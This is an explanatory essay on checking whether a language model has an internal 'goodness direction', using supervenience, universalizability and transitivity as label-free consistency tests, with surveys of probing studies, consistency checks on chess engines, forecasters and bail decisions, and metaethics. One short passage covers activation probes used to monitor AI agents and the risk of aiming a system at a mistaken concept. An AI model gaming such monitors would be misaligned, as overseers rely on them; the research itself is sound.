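# Supervenience, universalizability and transitivity as checks on a language model's goodness direction without moral labels

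## What a goodness direction is and what it means to check one without labels

A language model computes long lists of numbers as it reads a text, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to ideas such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is favourable. A goodness direction would be a pattern of this kind for ethics, a direction in the model's internal activity along which situations run from worse to better. Testing a candidate is hard because people don't agree on which moral judgments are correct. One proposal is to test for formal features that any moral judgment should have, whatever its content. These are supervenience (the same facts must get the same verdict), universalizability (swapping the people involved must not change the verdict) and transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C).

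### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. The list has 2,048 numbers in a small model such as OLMo-2 1B and more in larger ones. For a text x, h(x) stands for the activations at one chosen layer. Researchers usually take them at the last token or average them over all the tokens.

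A direction w is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number:

w·h(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x)

The score w·h(x) is the projection of h(x) onto w, up to a constant factor. A *goodness direction* is a w whose score someone interprets as a measure of how good the situation described in x is. A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that estimates a feature from a model's activations. Many probes pass the score through a logistic curve, σ(w·h(x) + b), to turn it into a probability. Because the curve always rises, the order of the cases still depends on w alone.

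One popular way of finding w, the difference of means, needs no training. Suppose Ana borrows 200 euros from Ben and promises to repay him on Friday. When Friday comes she has the money, and she either repays it or keeps it. Take that contrast and two more like it, and pretend that the model has only two numbers per text (all the values here are invented):

| Sentence | h(x) | Score with w = (3, 0) |
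|---|---|---|
| Ana repaid Ben on Friday, as she had promised. | (4, 1) | 12 |
| Ana kept the money she had promised to repay Ben. | (1, 2) | 3 |
| The driver stopped to help the injured cyclist. | (5, 3) | 15 |
| The driver went past the injured cyclist. | (2, 3) | 6 |
| The clerk gave the customer the right change. | (3, 2) | 9 |
| The clerk short-changed the customer. | (0, 1) | 0 |

The three better sentences average (4, 2) and the three worse ones average (1, 2). Subtracting gives w = (3, 0). A new sentence, "Ana repaid Ben a month late", has activations (2, 7). It scores 6, between the scores for repaying on time and not repaying, which seems about right.

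The second number dropped out because it averaged 2 in both groups. If the better sentences had also been longer, and the second number had risen with length, w would have mixed length with goodness, and we could not have detected this from the arithmetic. Length is easy to control for, but it is much harder to control for a *rival feature* such as social approval or legality, which differs from goodness but accompanies it in most sentences anyone would think to write.

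The direction also depends on the method used to find it, so the same model and sentences can yield several candidates for one concept. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes an alternative to the difference of means that takes the difference within each pair and uses the axis along which those differences vary most. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried both methods and a trained probe on the same moral sentences in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. The trained probes and the differences of means gave directions with a cosine of 0.67 to 0.72 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles), while the pairwise method classified poorly.

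### One case or two

A *pointwise score* is the number that a direction gives to one case considered by itself. A *pairwise choice* is the result of considering two cases together and having to pick the better one. Some probes trained on pairs still rely on pointwise scores. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on the activations for a preferred answer minus the activations for a rejected one. But w·(h(A) − h(B)) equals w·h(A) − w·h(B), so the trained probe just subtracts one score from another. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared a direction fitted on single scenarios with one fitted on differences between scenarios. The paired version was slightly better at picking the more pleasant of two scenarios, but the model read each scenario alone in both versions.

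A model makes a choice in the full sense only if both cases are in the same prompt, so that its computation about one can depend on the other. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) showed 14 open-weight models two versions of a short phrase, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child", as Option A and Option B, and recorded which letter each model favoured. The models picked the better version in about 90% of pairs.

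However, the components behind a choice between two options were not always the same as those behind a verdict on a single case. In each model, Liga and colleagues had located ten attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that help produce the verdict on a single phrase. When a moral phrase stood alone, followed only by "is", removing those heads reduced the model's preference for the better version more than removing any random set of ten did in 13 of the 14 models. When the model was given two options, this held in only 6. A clean result for a model's pointwise scores is therefore weak evidence about its pairwise choices, so a tester has to check both.

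### Monitoring and aiming

A modest use for a goodness direction is monitoring. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that linear probes on a model's activations detect unsafe behaviour by AI agents more reliably than the outputs of safety guards do. A trustworthy goodness direction would extend this to harms that nobody had listed in advance. A plan that scored very low could trigger an alarm before the model carried it out.

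The ambitious reason to look for a goodness direction is to aim a system at its own concept of goodness. An Alignment Forum post, *plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based rl agi*, proposes finding the activations that stand for "human flourishing" in a future AI and attaching a high value to them, so that the system favours plans involving that concept. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes something similar and includes the process of moral philosophy among the possible targets. With this approach, nobody has to write down what goodness is. The difficulty, which the first post includes in its list of questions, is knowing whether those activations stand for human flourishing or for a person saying the words "human flourishing". Such a mistake in a monitor produces false alarms and missed detections, but in an objective it makes the system work towards the wrong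 thing.

A direction that works for monitoring may not work for aiming. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compared directions for reading a concept with directions for *steering*, which means adding w to the activations to change what the model does. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Nobody has shown that the two match more often for goodness.

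### The trouble with moral labels

The natural way to check a candidate direction is to collect *moral labels*, which are human verdicts on cases, and see whether the direction's scores agree with them. Early work did this. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) reported a "moral direction" in BERT, a language model tiny by present standards. The researchers gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?" and took the main axis along which its representations varied. Scores along that axis correlated at 0.78 and 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of two groups of people, 29 students and 234 crowdworkers. The direction scored "killing time" and "killing people" sensibly, but it scored eating meat about the same as stealing, which neither group did.

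A correlation of 0.79 with what people say is impressive for such a simple method, but it measures only agreement with opinion. Schramowski and colleagues presented the direction as reflecting the social norms in the training text and warned against using such models for actual moral advice. A direction for social approval would pass the same test, probably with a higher correlation.

Larger datasets do not remove the problem. The ETHICS benchmark, which much of this research uses, has more than 130,000 examples labeled by English-speaking crowdworkers. According to Freire and colleagues, workers on its utilitarian part ranked scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US, and other workers then ranked them again and discarded sets with substantial disagreement. This makes the data clean but removes most of the contested cases, where it would be most useful to know what a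 direction does.

Labels also become less useful as models improve. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people rate language models' moral advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or better. Those ratings are also human judgments, so they cannot settle whether the advice is better. But if a model does judge some cases better than its annotators, a test against their labels will mark it wrong wherever they disagree, which is where the result would matter most. A direction that copies the annotators' mistakes will then score higher than one that avoids them.

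A linear probe's high accuracy in reading a feature is weak evidence that the model organises anything around that feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe with enough numbers as input can recover almost any smooth feature, even from a network with random weights. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for near-perfect recovery. The real-world tests use vision models, but the mathematics is general, and a probe on a language model can use thousands of numbers per token.

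Labels are still useful. If a direction ranks mocking a crying child above comforting one, we can tell without any theory that it is not a goodness direction. The difference-of-means recipe also relies on someone having sorted the sentences into better and worse. A *label-free check* compares a model's outputs with one another rather than with moral labels, so it can still work when the labels run out.

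### Do models have one such direction?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because different studies have looked for different things under the name of morality.

Reblitz-Richardson started from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account in which moral judgment draws on several separate concerns (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and trained a probe for each concern to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. In OLMo-2 1B, the six directions were clearly distinct but pointed partly the same way, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26. The same method gave a mean of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. So the moral directions share something that the directions for other concepts do not.

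The shared part looks more like a signal that a text concerns a moral matter than a goodness direction, because it came from contrasting moral text with neutral text. "Ana repaid Ben, as she had promised" and "Ana kept the money she had promised to repay" are both moral sentences, so a direction that separates moral from neutral text could give them the same score. The signal may not even be specific to morality. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether it reflects the emotional charge of moral sentences, and all the models tested come from one family.

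Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, contrasted right answers with wrong ones. They trained probes on five parts of ETHICS, each built around one ethical framework, and tested every probe on the other four parts. A probe trained on deontology (duties and rules) reached 0.67 accuracy on virtue, while one trained on commonsense morality reached 0.51 on justice, about chance. Xu and colleagues concluded that models do not have a single good/bad dimension. Their follow-up tests weaken this conclusion somewhat, because the probes' predictions for a scenario correlated only weakly with their predictions for a paraphrase of it. This suggests that the probes had partly learned the wording of the benchmark's templates. If each framework has its own template, probes could fail to transfer even in a model with a common goodness direction.

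The best evidence for a common direction comes from Liga and colleagues, because the better and worse versions of their phrases differed by only one to three tokens. Some pairs differed morally and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories confirmed the sorting. The difference of means from the moral pairs alone pointed in much the same direction as the one from the non-moral pairs alone, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction to the activations made verdicts of every kind more favourable in all 14 models.

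That direction does separate better from worse, but it is uncomfortably broad. It moves verdicts on mocking a child, hacking at a hedge and a harvest after a drought. The models can distinguish these kinds of matter, since when prompted to classify a phrase, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81 to 92% of the time. But the shared direction depends little on the category. Yu and colleagues found separable directions for five moral foundations in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they contrasted each foundation with the others or with social conventions, which again separates topics rather than better from worse.

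Together, these results suggest that models have a general evaluative direction and several more specific moral ones. None of the studies isolates a direction for moral goodness alone, so any proposed goodness direction is only a candidate and needs a test that does not rely on the labels used to find it.

### The three features, applied to the loan

*Supervenience* is the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A goodness direction must therefore give the same score to "Ana kept the money she owed Ben" and "Ben never got back the money that Ana owed him and still had", because both describe the same events.

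*Universalizability* is the thesis that a moral judgment about one case commits the judge to the same judgment about every case with the same general features, whoever is involved. The score therefore must not change when Ana and Ben swap roles as borrower and lender.

*Transitivity* means that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. For example, if repaying on Friday is better than repaying a month late, and repaying a month late is better than never repaying, then repaying on Friday must be better than never repaying.

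Each of these yields a consistency rule, which is a rule about how the correct outputs for related inputs must be related to each other. A tester can apply it without having to say how wrong it was of Ana to keep the money.

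## Consistency rules as tests where no answer key exists

The rules for the loan resemble tests that researchers already use for other judgments that nobody can check against a known answer. Chess engines play so much better than people that no grandmaster can say whether an engine is right to give White a 60% chance of winning from a particular position. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 until 2040. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models in such fields by checking whether their answers are consistent with one another.

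Suppose a model f gives answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) to inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The true answers are y₁, …, yₙ, which nobody knows. A consistency rule pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between answers, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

To apply a consistency rule, the tester finds inputs that satisfy a condition P and checks whether the model's answers satisfy a condition Q. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has therefore made a mistake, whatever Argentina's real chances are.

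The three moral checks have the same form as rules for chess, forecasting and bail:

| Field | P (relation between inputs) | Q (relation between true answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Two positions are mirror images, with the colours swapped | Equal evaluations |
| Forecasting | One question is the negation of the other | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Bail | Two defendants differ only in that one has a worse record | The one with the worse record does not get the more lenient decision |
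| Ethics: supervenience | Two texts describe the same events | Equal goodness |
| Ethics: universalizability | Two cases differ only in who plays which part | Equal goodness |
| Ethics: transitivity | Three comparisons cover the same three cases | The verdicts do not run in a circle |

### Failing and passing

If all of a model's answers were true, they would satisfy the consistency rule Q, so when they violate Q, at least one of them is false. The violation doesn't show which one. A forecaster who gives Argentina a higher chance of winning the tournament than of getting through the group stage may be overrating the first chance or underrating the second.

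When Q requires two answers to be equal, the gap between them also sets a minimum on the error. If the true answer to both questions is y and the model gives a and b, then |a − y| + |b − y| ≥ |a − b|, so at least one answer is off by half the gap or more. A goodness direction's scores have no natural unit, so a gap can be interpreted only by comparing it with other gaps. In the invented loan example, repaying late scored 6 and never repaying scored 3, so a gap of 3 between two descriptions of the same loan would be as large as the difference between those two acts.

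Fluri and colleagues preferred *soundness* (flagging only real errors) to *completeness* (flagging every error). They mostly used rules that hold without exception and accepted missing any mistake that breaks no such rule. This is a sensible choice for finding bugs, since a single counterexample shows that a model isn't fully reliable.

Passing a consistency check shows much less than failing one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks, including negation and paraphrase. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a more extreme example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, where a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Passing is similarly limited evidence about choices, because theorems in decision theory show that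 a set of choices satisfies the axioms of rationality exactly when some objective could have produced it. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes the axioms useful for testing AI systems without labels, but warns that the beliefs and values behind a model's rational choices "could be terrible".

### Chess, forecasts and bail decisions

In 2023 the clearest examples of superhuman judgment were game engines, so Fluri and colleagues began with the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela searches possible continuations and scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers swapped the two sides in 400,000 positions from a database of human games, and the score changed by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of them.

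The engine was less consistent when the board was rotated. Rotation preserves the value of a position only if the board has no pawns, which move in one direction, and neither player can castle. Such positions are rare in real games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random. Of these, 0.6% had a gap above 0.25. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points, in which case at least one of the two estimates was wrong by more than 34 points.

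Random sampling is a slow way to find such cases. A genetic algorithm, which altered and recombined positions to widen the gap, found up to nine times as many severe failures but no more small ones. Stockfish, an engine that searches differently, also broke every rule on some positions, and Fluri and colleagues concluded that a stronger engine isn't necessarily more consistent.

The forecasting test used 380 questions in 1,220 variants on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since superseded. A violation counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 11% of cases and the paraphrase rule in 12.5%. In 16% of cases, its forecasts for successive years moved in an impossible direction, such as a sprint record getting slower. Its worst result was 59% for Bayes' rule, which requires the chance of A given B times the chance of B to equal the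 chance of B given A times the chance of A. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. In a paraphrase control, randomness in the models' replies explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. A direction's score doesn't have this randomness, because the same text always produces essentially the same activations.

The bail experiment comes closest to ethics. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects, wrote five versions of each that were more favorable to the suspect and five that were less favorable, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved the wrong way when the record changed. Most of these involved an answer of "undecided", and only 10 were reversals between yes and no. The researchers thought the rate was low because each record had only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easy to apply. They added that decisions made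 this way are not necessarily legally correct.

Another legal experiment shows how much access to a model's internals helps. A small classifier predicted whether a case involved a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction. Fluri and colleagues then used the classifier's attention weights to find the most influential fact in each case. Rewording that fact flipped half of the "no violation" predictions. A tester with a goodness direction has the same kind of access and can look for the wordings that move the score most.

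### Stricter tests since 2023

Apart from experiments that reword moral cases, much of the later work still tests forecasts, whose outcomes eventually become known. The rules have become more thorough, and Paleka and colleagues used ten of them, measuring each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar check a model's forecasts by looking for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets against them that makes money whatever happens. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and a third against their combination makes about 0.011 units in every outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly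 when no probability distribution fits the forecasts, so for a fixed set of events, this one test catches every violation of the laws of probability.

They applied it to 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported better results, with most models doing very well on two simple rules, but easy rules soon stop distinguishing between good models.

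Two of Andrews and Sarkar's side experiments, both on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, are relevant to moral tests. In one, adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the forecasts less coherent. In the other, asking for all 14 forecasts in one prompt, rather than one at a time, removed nearly all of the incoherence. A tester who puts both versions of a moral case into one prompt may therefore learn only that the model can make its answers match.

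### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasting is a good place to ask this because the outcomes eventually provide an answer key. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, leaving out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Some questions came from forecasting platforms and others from news articles. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's violations, measured by guaranteed profit, and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

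| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best rule requires that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equal the chance of both A and B. None of the three moral checks resembles it. The rule closest to supervenience is the paraphrase rule, which was a mediocre guide to accuracy on one set of questions and a poor one on the other.

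General ability probably explains part of the correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules combined. A second measure of violations correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Andrews and Sarkar found an even higher rank correlation of 0.91 on stock returns across their 15 models, although the outcomes may have been in some of those models' training data.

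Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained small models on questions generated from past news, rewarding accurate and well-calibrated answers. The forecasts became more consistent too, although the training didn't target consistency.

Making forecasts consistent is a much less reliable way to make them accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the change makes it wrong.

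Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced its first answers with nearby consistent ones. This made it more consistent on the rules it used, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. Strong negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17%.

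Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts by GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. The best method used a model that read the reasoning behind each forecast and had been trained partly on the outcomes of past questions. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82 to 90%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A model repairing inconsistent moral verdicts would also have reasoning to read, but it would have no outcomes to train on.

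### From forecasts to moral verdicts

The framework assumes that a true answer exists even though nobody knows it. This holds in chess, where every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, and in forecasting, where an event either happens or doesn't. Philosophers have long disputed whether it holds in ethics. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so on their view the argument applies to ethics unchanged.

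Someone who denies that there are moral truths can't infer from a violation that one of the verdicts is false, but can still say that the verdicts break a rule that moral judgments have to follow. That is enough to reject a candidate direction, since a direction that breaks such rules isn't measuring goodness, whether or not there are moral truths. But if there are none, a pass can't be evidence that the direction is close to the moral truth. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), which uses disagreement between experts to show that they can't all be fully correct, limits its method to factual questions with a fixed list of answers.

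The tester must also be able to verify P. In chess, the rules determine whether two positions are equivalent. In forecasting, verification takes some care but is manageable. Yuan and colleagues had one language model write related questions and another check the relations, then reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no errors. In ethics, deciding that two cases are the same in every way that matters can itself be a moral judgment. For example, one doctor may stop a treatment and another may never start it, with the same result for the patient. A tester who puts both in one *equivalence class*, the set of descriptions that a check counts as the same case, will report a violation whenever their scores differ, even though many people would say that they should differ.

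Even the bail rule has moral content. Fluri and colleagues first considered asking whether a suspect would reoffend, as earlier studies had. They chose bail instead because an extra crime might conceivably lower the chance of reoffending, whereas they were sure it would be unfair for an extra crime to help someone get bail. Most people would agree, but the rule then tests whether the model shares a moral view. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly notes that a proof assistant can confirm that a solution meets its specification even when the specification is wrong, and in a consistency test the specification is the choice of P and Q.

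Moral questions differ from forecasts mainly because no event settles them. Paleka and colleagues needed the actual outcomes to discover that their conditional-probability rule was informative and their "A or B" rule was not. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that true answers are also needed to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Two possible worlds can contain the same model outputs but different true answers. Any method that ignores the true answers must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. For methods that check a model's agreement with itself, the worst-case error is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

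The worst case need not be typical, and the correlations suggest that forecasting is some way from it. But researchers needed to know the outcomes to find this out. In ethics, the nearest substitute for outcomes would be moral labels, which record only human opinion.

Consistency may also be less closely linked to correctness in ethics than in forecasting. Paleka and colleagues suspect that a forecaster can't satisfy many different rules without a consistent model of the world, and learning from real events pushes that model toward accuracy. In ethics, a model of what people approve of could be as consistent as a model of what is good, and human text contains plenty of material for learning what people approve of.

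### When the model sees more than the tester

When a model judges better than people do, an apparent violation may be the tester's mistake. In chess, for example, a beginner who forgot that pawns move in only one direction would expect a position with pawns to keep its value when the board is rotated. Leela would score the two boards differently, and the beginner would wrongly report a bug, though anyone who knows the rules could correct the mistake.

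A tester may misjudge which differences between cases matter morally, and there may be nobody to correct them. Suppose two descriptions of a farm differ only in whether the hens have room to turn around. A tester who thinks this has no moral importance will treat the descriptions as the same case and mark the model down for scoring them differently. If the hens' comfort does matter, the test penalises the model for detecting a moral difference that the tester missed, just as a test against moral labels would.

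Sound rules reduce the risk. It is hard to believe that even a very wise judge would find a moral difference between two texts that differ only in the order of their sentences or in an invented name. But these rules are less complete, and this becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because a strong model will rarely fail on such small changes. Fluri and colleagues expected the remaining failures to become so rare that only a directed search would find them. They also suggested relaxing soundness and having people or trusted models vet each apparent violation. For a superhuman moral judge, that vetting would reintroduce the human judgment that the test was meant to avoid.

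More computation can partly distinguish gaps caused by a model's errors from gaps caused by treating morally different cases as equivalent. When the chess engine Leela searched eight times as many positions, it failed one rule 3 to 6.6 times less often. That rule compares the score before and after the engine's own recommended move, so the gaps were mostly errors that further search corrected. Someone testing a goodness direction could similarly let the model reason about each version of a case before reading its score. If the gap between versions shrinks, it probably came from noise or a quirk of wording. If it persists, the tester has reason to recheck whether the cases are morally equivalent, though a stable bias in the model could also explain it.

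The tester can also look for the feature that causes the gap. If the score depends on whether the hens can turn around, it should move in the same direction when that detail changes in descriptions of other farms. People can then judge whether the detail matters, which is easier than judging how good each farm is. But this works only if people can recognise and describe the feature. Otherwise they can't tell a moral insight from a bug.

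## Supervenience: the same facts must get the same moral score

A tester who is unsure which differences matter morally can start with cases that don't differ at all. Suppose managers at two different banks each embezzle a client's money, and the amount, the method, the client's trust and every later consequence are the same. It is hard to see how one theft could be wrong and the other right. Tristram McPherson opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* with a similar example. Philosophers say that moral properties *supervene* on other properties, which McPherson calls the *base*.

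R. M. Hare applied the word "supervenience" to ethics in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He argued that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone exactly like him in every other respect must have been good too. Moore (1922) had made a similar claim in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* without using the word. He added that exactly similar things must be good to the same degree. This version suits a goodness direction, because its scores come in degrees. Moore also pointed out that anything exactly like a yellow patch must be yellow. Properties other than goodness can therefore supervene.

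Moore's claim covers only what a thing is like in itself, which is too narrow for acts. Whether Ana may keep 200 euros depends on whether she borrowed them and what she promised, so the base for an act has to include its history and circumstances.

### Weak, strong and global forms

The thesis has several forms, which differ in what they compare. A *possible world* is a complete way things could have been, down to the number of stars. b(c) stands for all the base facts about a case c, and g(c) stands for how good the case is.

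- *Weak supervenience:* for any two cases c and d in the same possible world, b(c) = b(d) ⟹ g(c) = g(d).
- *Strong supervenience:* the same holds for any two possible cases, even if they belong to different worlds.
- *Global supervenience:* if two whole worlds have the same pattern of base facts, they have the same pattern of moral facts.

Weak supervenience allows moral principles to vary from world to world. For example, an act could be right in one world exactly when it maximises happiness, and right in another exactly when it satisfies Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow). Each world is consistent within itself, but a lie that maximises happiness could be right in the first world while an exactly similar lie is wrong in the second, which strong supervenience rules out.

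The global form can overlook differences between individual cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives Brad Petrie's example in symbols; here it is restated with loans. In one world, Ana and Carla default in exactly the same way, but only Ana's default is wrong. In another, Ana's default is the same as before but isn't wrong, and Carla repays. The two worlds have different base facts because Carla behaves differently, so this pair doesn't violate global supervenience. Paull and Sider replied that if such worlds are possible, then so are two worlds containing only one default each, and that pair would violate global supervenience. Whether the global form implies the strong one remains controversial.

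### Common ground between realists and their opponents

Many philosophers regard supervenience as a conceptual truth, one that follows from the meaning of moral words, as "bachelors are unmarried" follows from the meaning of "bachelor". Their main evidence is how strange a denial sounds. If someone insisted that one of two exactly similar acts was right and the other wrong, we would suspect them of misusing the words. Henry Sidgwick made a related point in *The Methods of Ethics*. He observed that we accept brute accidents in the physical world, but we don't accept that one act just happens to be right and another wrong, with nothing to explain the difference.

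The evidence isn't conclusive, because the person may understand the words and just be bad at ethics. Roberts (2018) argues in *Why believe in normative supervenience?* that none of the usual arguments shows that supervenience is a conceptual truth. But people who disagree about almost everything else in ethics can accept the thesis itself, as Väyrynen (2016) explains in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*. Some realists think goodness is a natural property, such as pleasantness. For them the thesis is trivial, because goodness can't change unless that natural property changes. Other realists think goodness is a property of its own kind, and they typically add that it supervenes on other properties. Nihilists think nothing is good or bad, so for them no two things ever differ morally.

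Expressivists, who think that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe moral facts, can restate the thesis as a rule about judgments. In this *ascriptive* form, which McPherson takes from James Klagge, people make a mistake if they give different moral verdicts on two cases they believe to be alike in every base respect. Expressivists also explain why we would follow such a rule. Hare thought that we use moral language to teach our standards to others, who can learn them only if our verdicts follow a pattern. Allan Gibbard derived the rule from the need for consistent plans. Critics such as Nicholas Sturgeon reply that these practical needs would explain consistency about situations we might actually face, but not about every possible world.

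If realists and anti-realists both expect moral judgments to supervene, then finding a direction that does so is no evidence for either view.

Simon Blackburn argued against moral realism on the ground that it has trouble explaining supervenience. He accepted that acts alike in every natural respect must be morally alike, as a matter of meaning. He also thought that no natural description implies a moral verdict by meaning alone, since utilitarians and Kantians can disagree without misusing words. So we can coherently imagine a world where a broken promise that maximises happiness is wrong, and a naturally identical world where it isn't. But we can't coherently imagine a single world where one such act is wrong and another exactly like it isn't. Blackburn asked why this mixture should be impossible if "wrong" names a real property and either verdict is conceivable on its own.

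A realist can answer that we know from our concepts that wrongness is some natural property, but not which one. The mixture is then impossible whichever property it is. Realists who think moral properties are a separate kind from natural ones can't give this answer. *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* (McPherson, 2011) argues that they have to accept a necessary connection that has no explanation, which counts against their view without refuting it.

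### Doubts about the thesis

Sturgeon has questioned whether any version of the thesis is both substantive and acceptable to everyone, because the base is hard to specify. If the base contains only natural properties, a theist may object that two naturally identical acts could differ in whether God approves of them. If it contains every non-moral property, someone who identifies goodness with pleasantness will count pleasantness as a moral property and exclude it. If two situations could differ only in how pleasant they are, they would then differ morally without differing in the base. Putting every property into the base avoids both objections but makes the thesis empty, because any moral difference would then be a difference in the base.

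McPherson excludes from the base only moral properties that form a kind of their own, along with any property whose definition must mention them. Everything else belongs to the base, including God's wishes and pleasantness. All realists can accept the resulting formula, but for those who think goodness is a natural property, it means only that goodness can't vary unless goodness varies. Sturgeon's point therefore survives in part, because the formula is less substantive for them than for other realists.

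Defining the base matters less to a tester than to a metaphysician, because a tester doesn't need a definition if both texts report the same facts of every kind, whether physical, psychological, legal or religious. However, McPherson cites *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism* (Atiq 2020) for the suggestion that the base should contain only *repeatable* properties, which more than one individual can have. This restriction does matter to a tester, because it excludes properties such as being Ana. If the base included being Ana, anyone else's default would automatically differ from hers, and supervenience would allow any amount of favouritism towards her.

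Other critics accept that the moral facts follow from the other facts in some sense but question how strong the connection is. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that we can conceive of utilitarianism being true and, equally, of Kantianism being true. If conceivability is a good guide to possibility, there are two possible worlds that differ only in which theory is true, and strong supervenience fails. McPherson replies that someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of its being 100 or 110, but shouldn't conclude that some possible plutonium atoms have 100 protons and others 110. Likewise, someone can be unsure which moral theory is true without thinking that its truth could vary between possible worlds.

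Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen have explored a weaker kind of necessity, which they call normative necessity. Rosen thinks the basic moral principles hold in every situation we normally consider when we ask what would have happened if some non-moral fact had been different, but fail in some very remote possible worlds. James Dreier objects that this makes morality a matter of luck, because a parent's love for a child could then have been evil with nothing else in the world any different.

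### The form that a test needs

A test on a model doesn't depend on the outcome of these disputes. Two wordings of Ana's default describe the same case in the same world, and that case can't be good to two different degrees. Hattiangadi's argument relies on comparing different worlds, which the tester never has to do. In Rosen's argument, the principles stay fixed whenever we vary ordinary facts, and rewording a text doesn't change even those facts.

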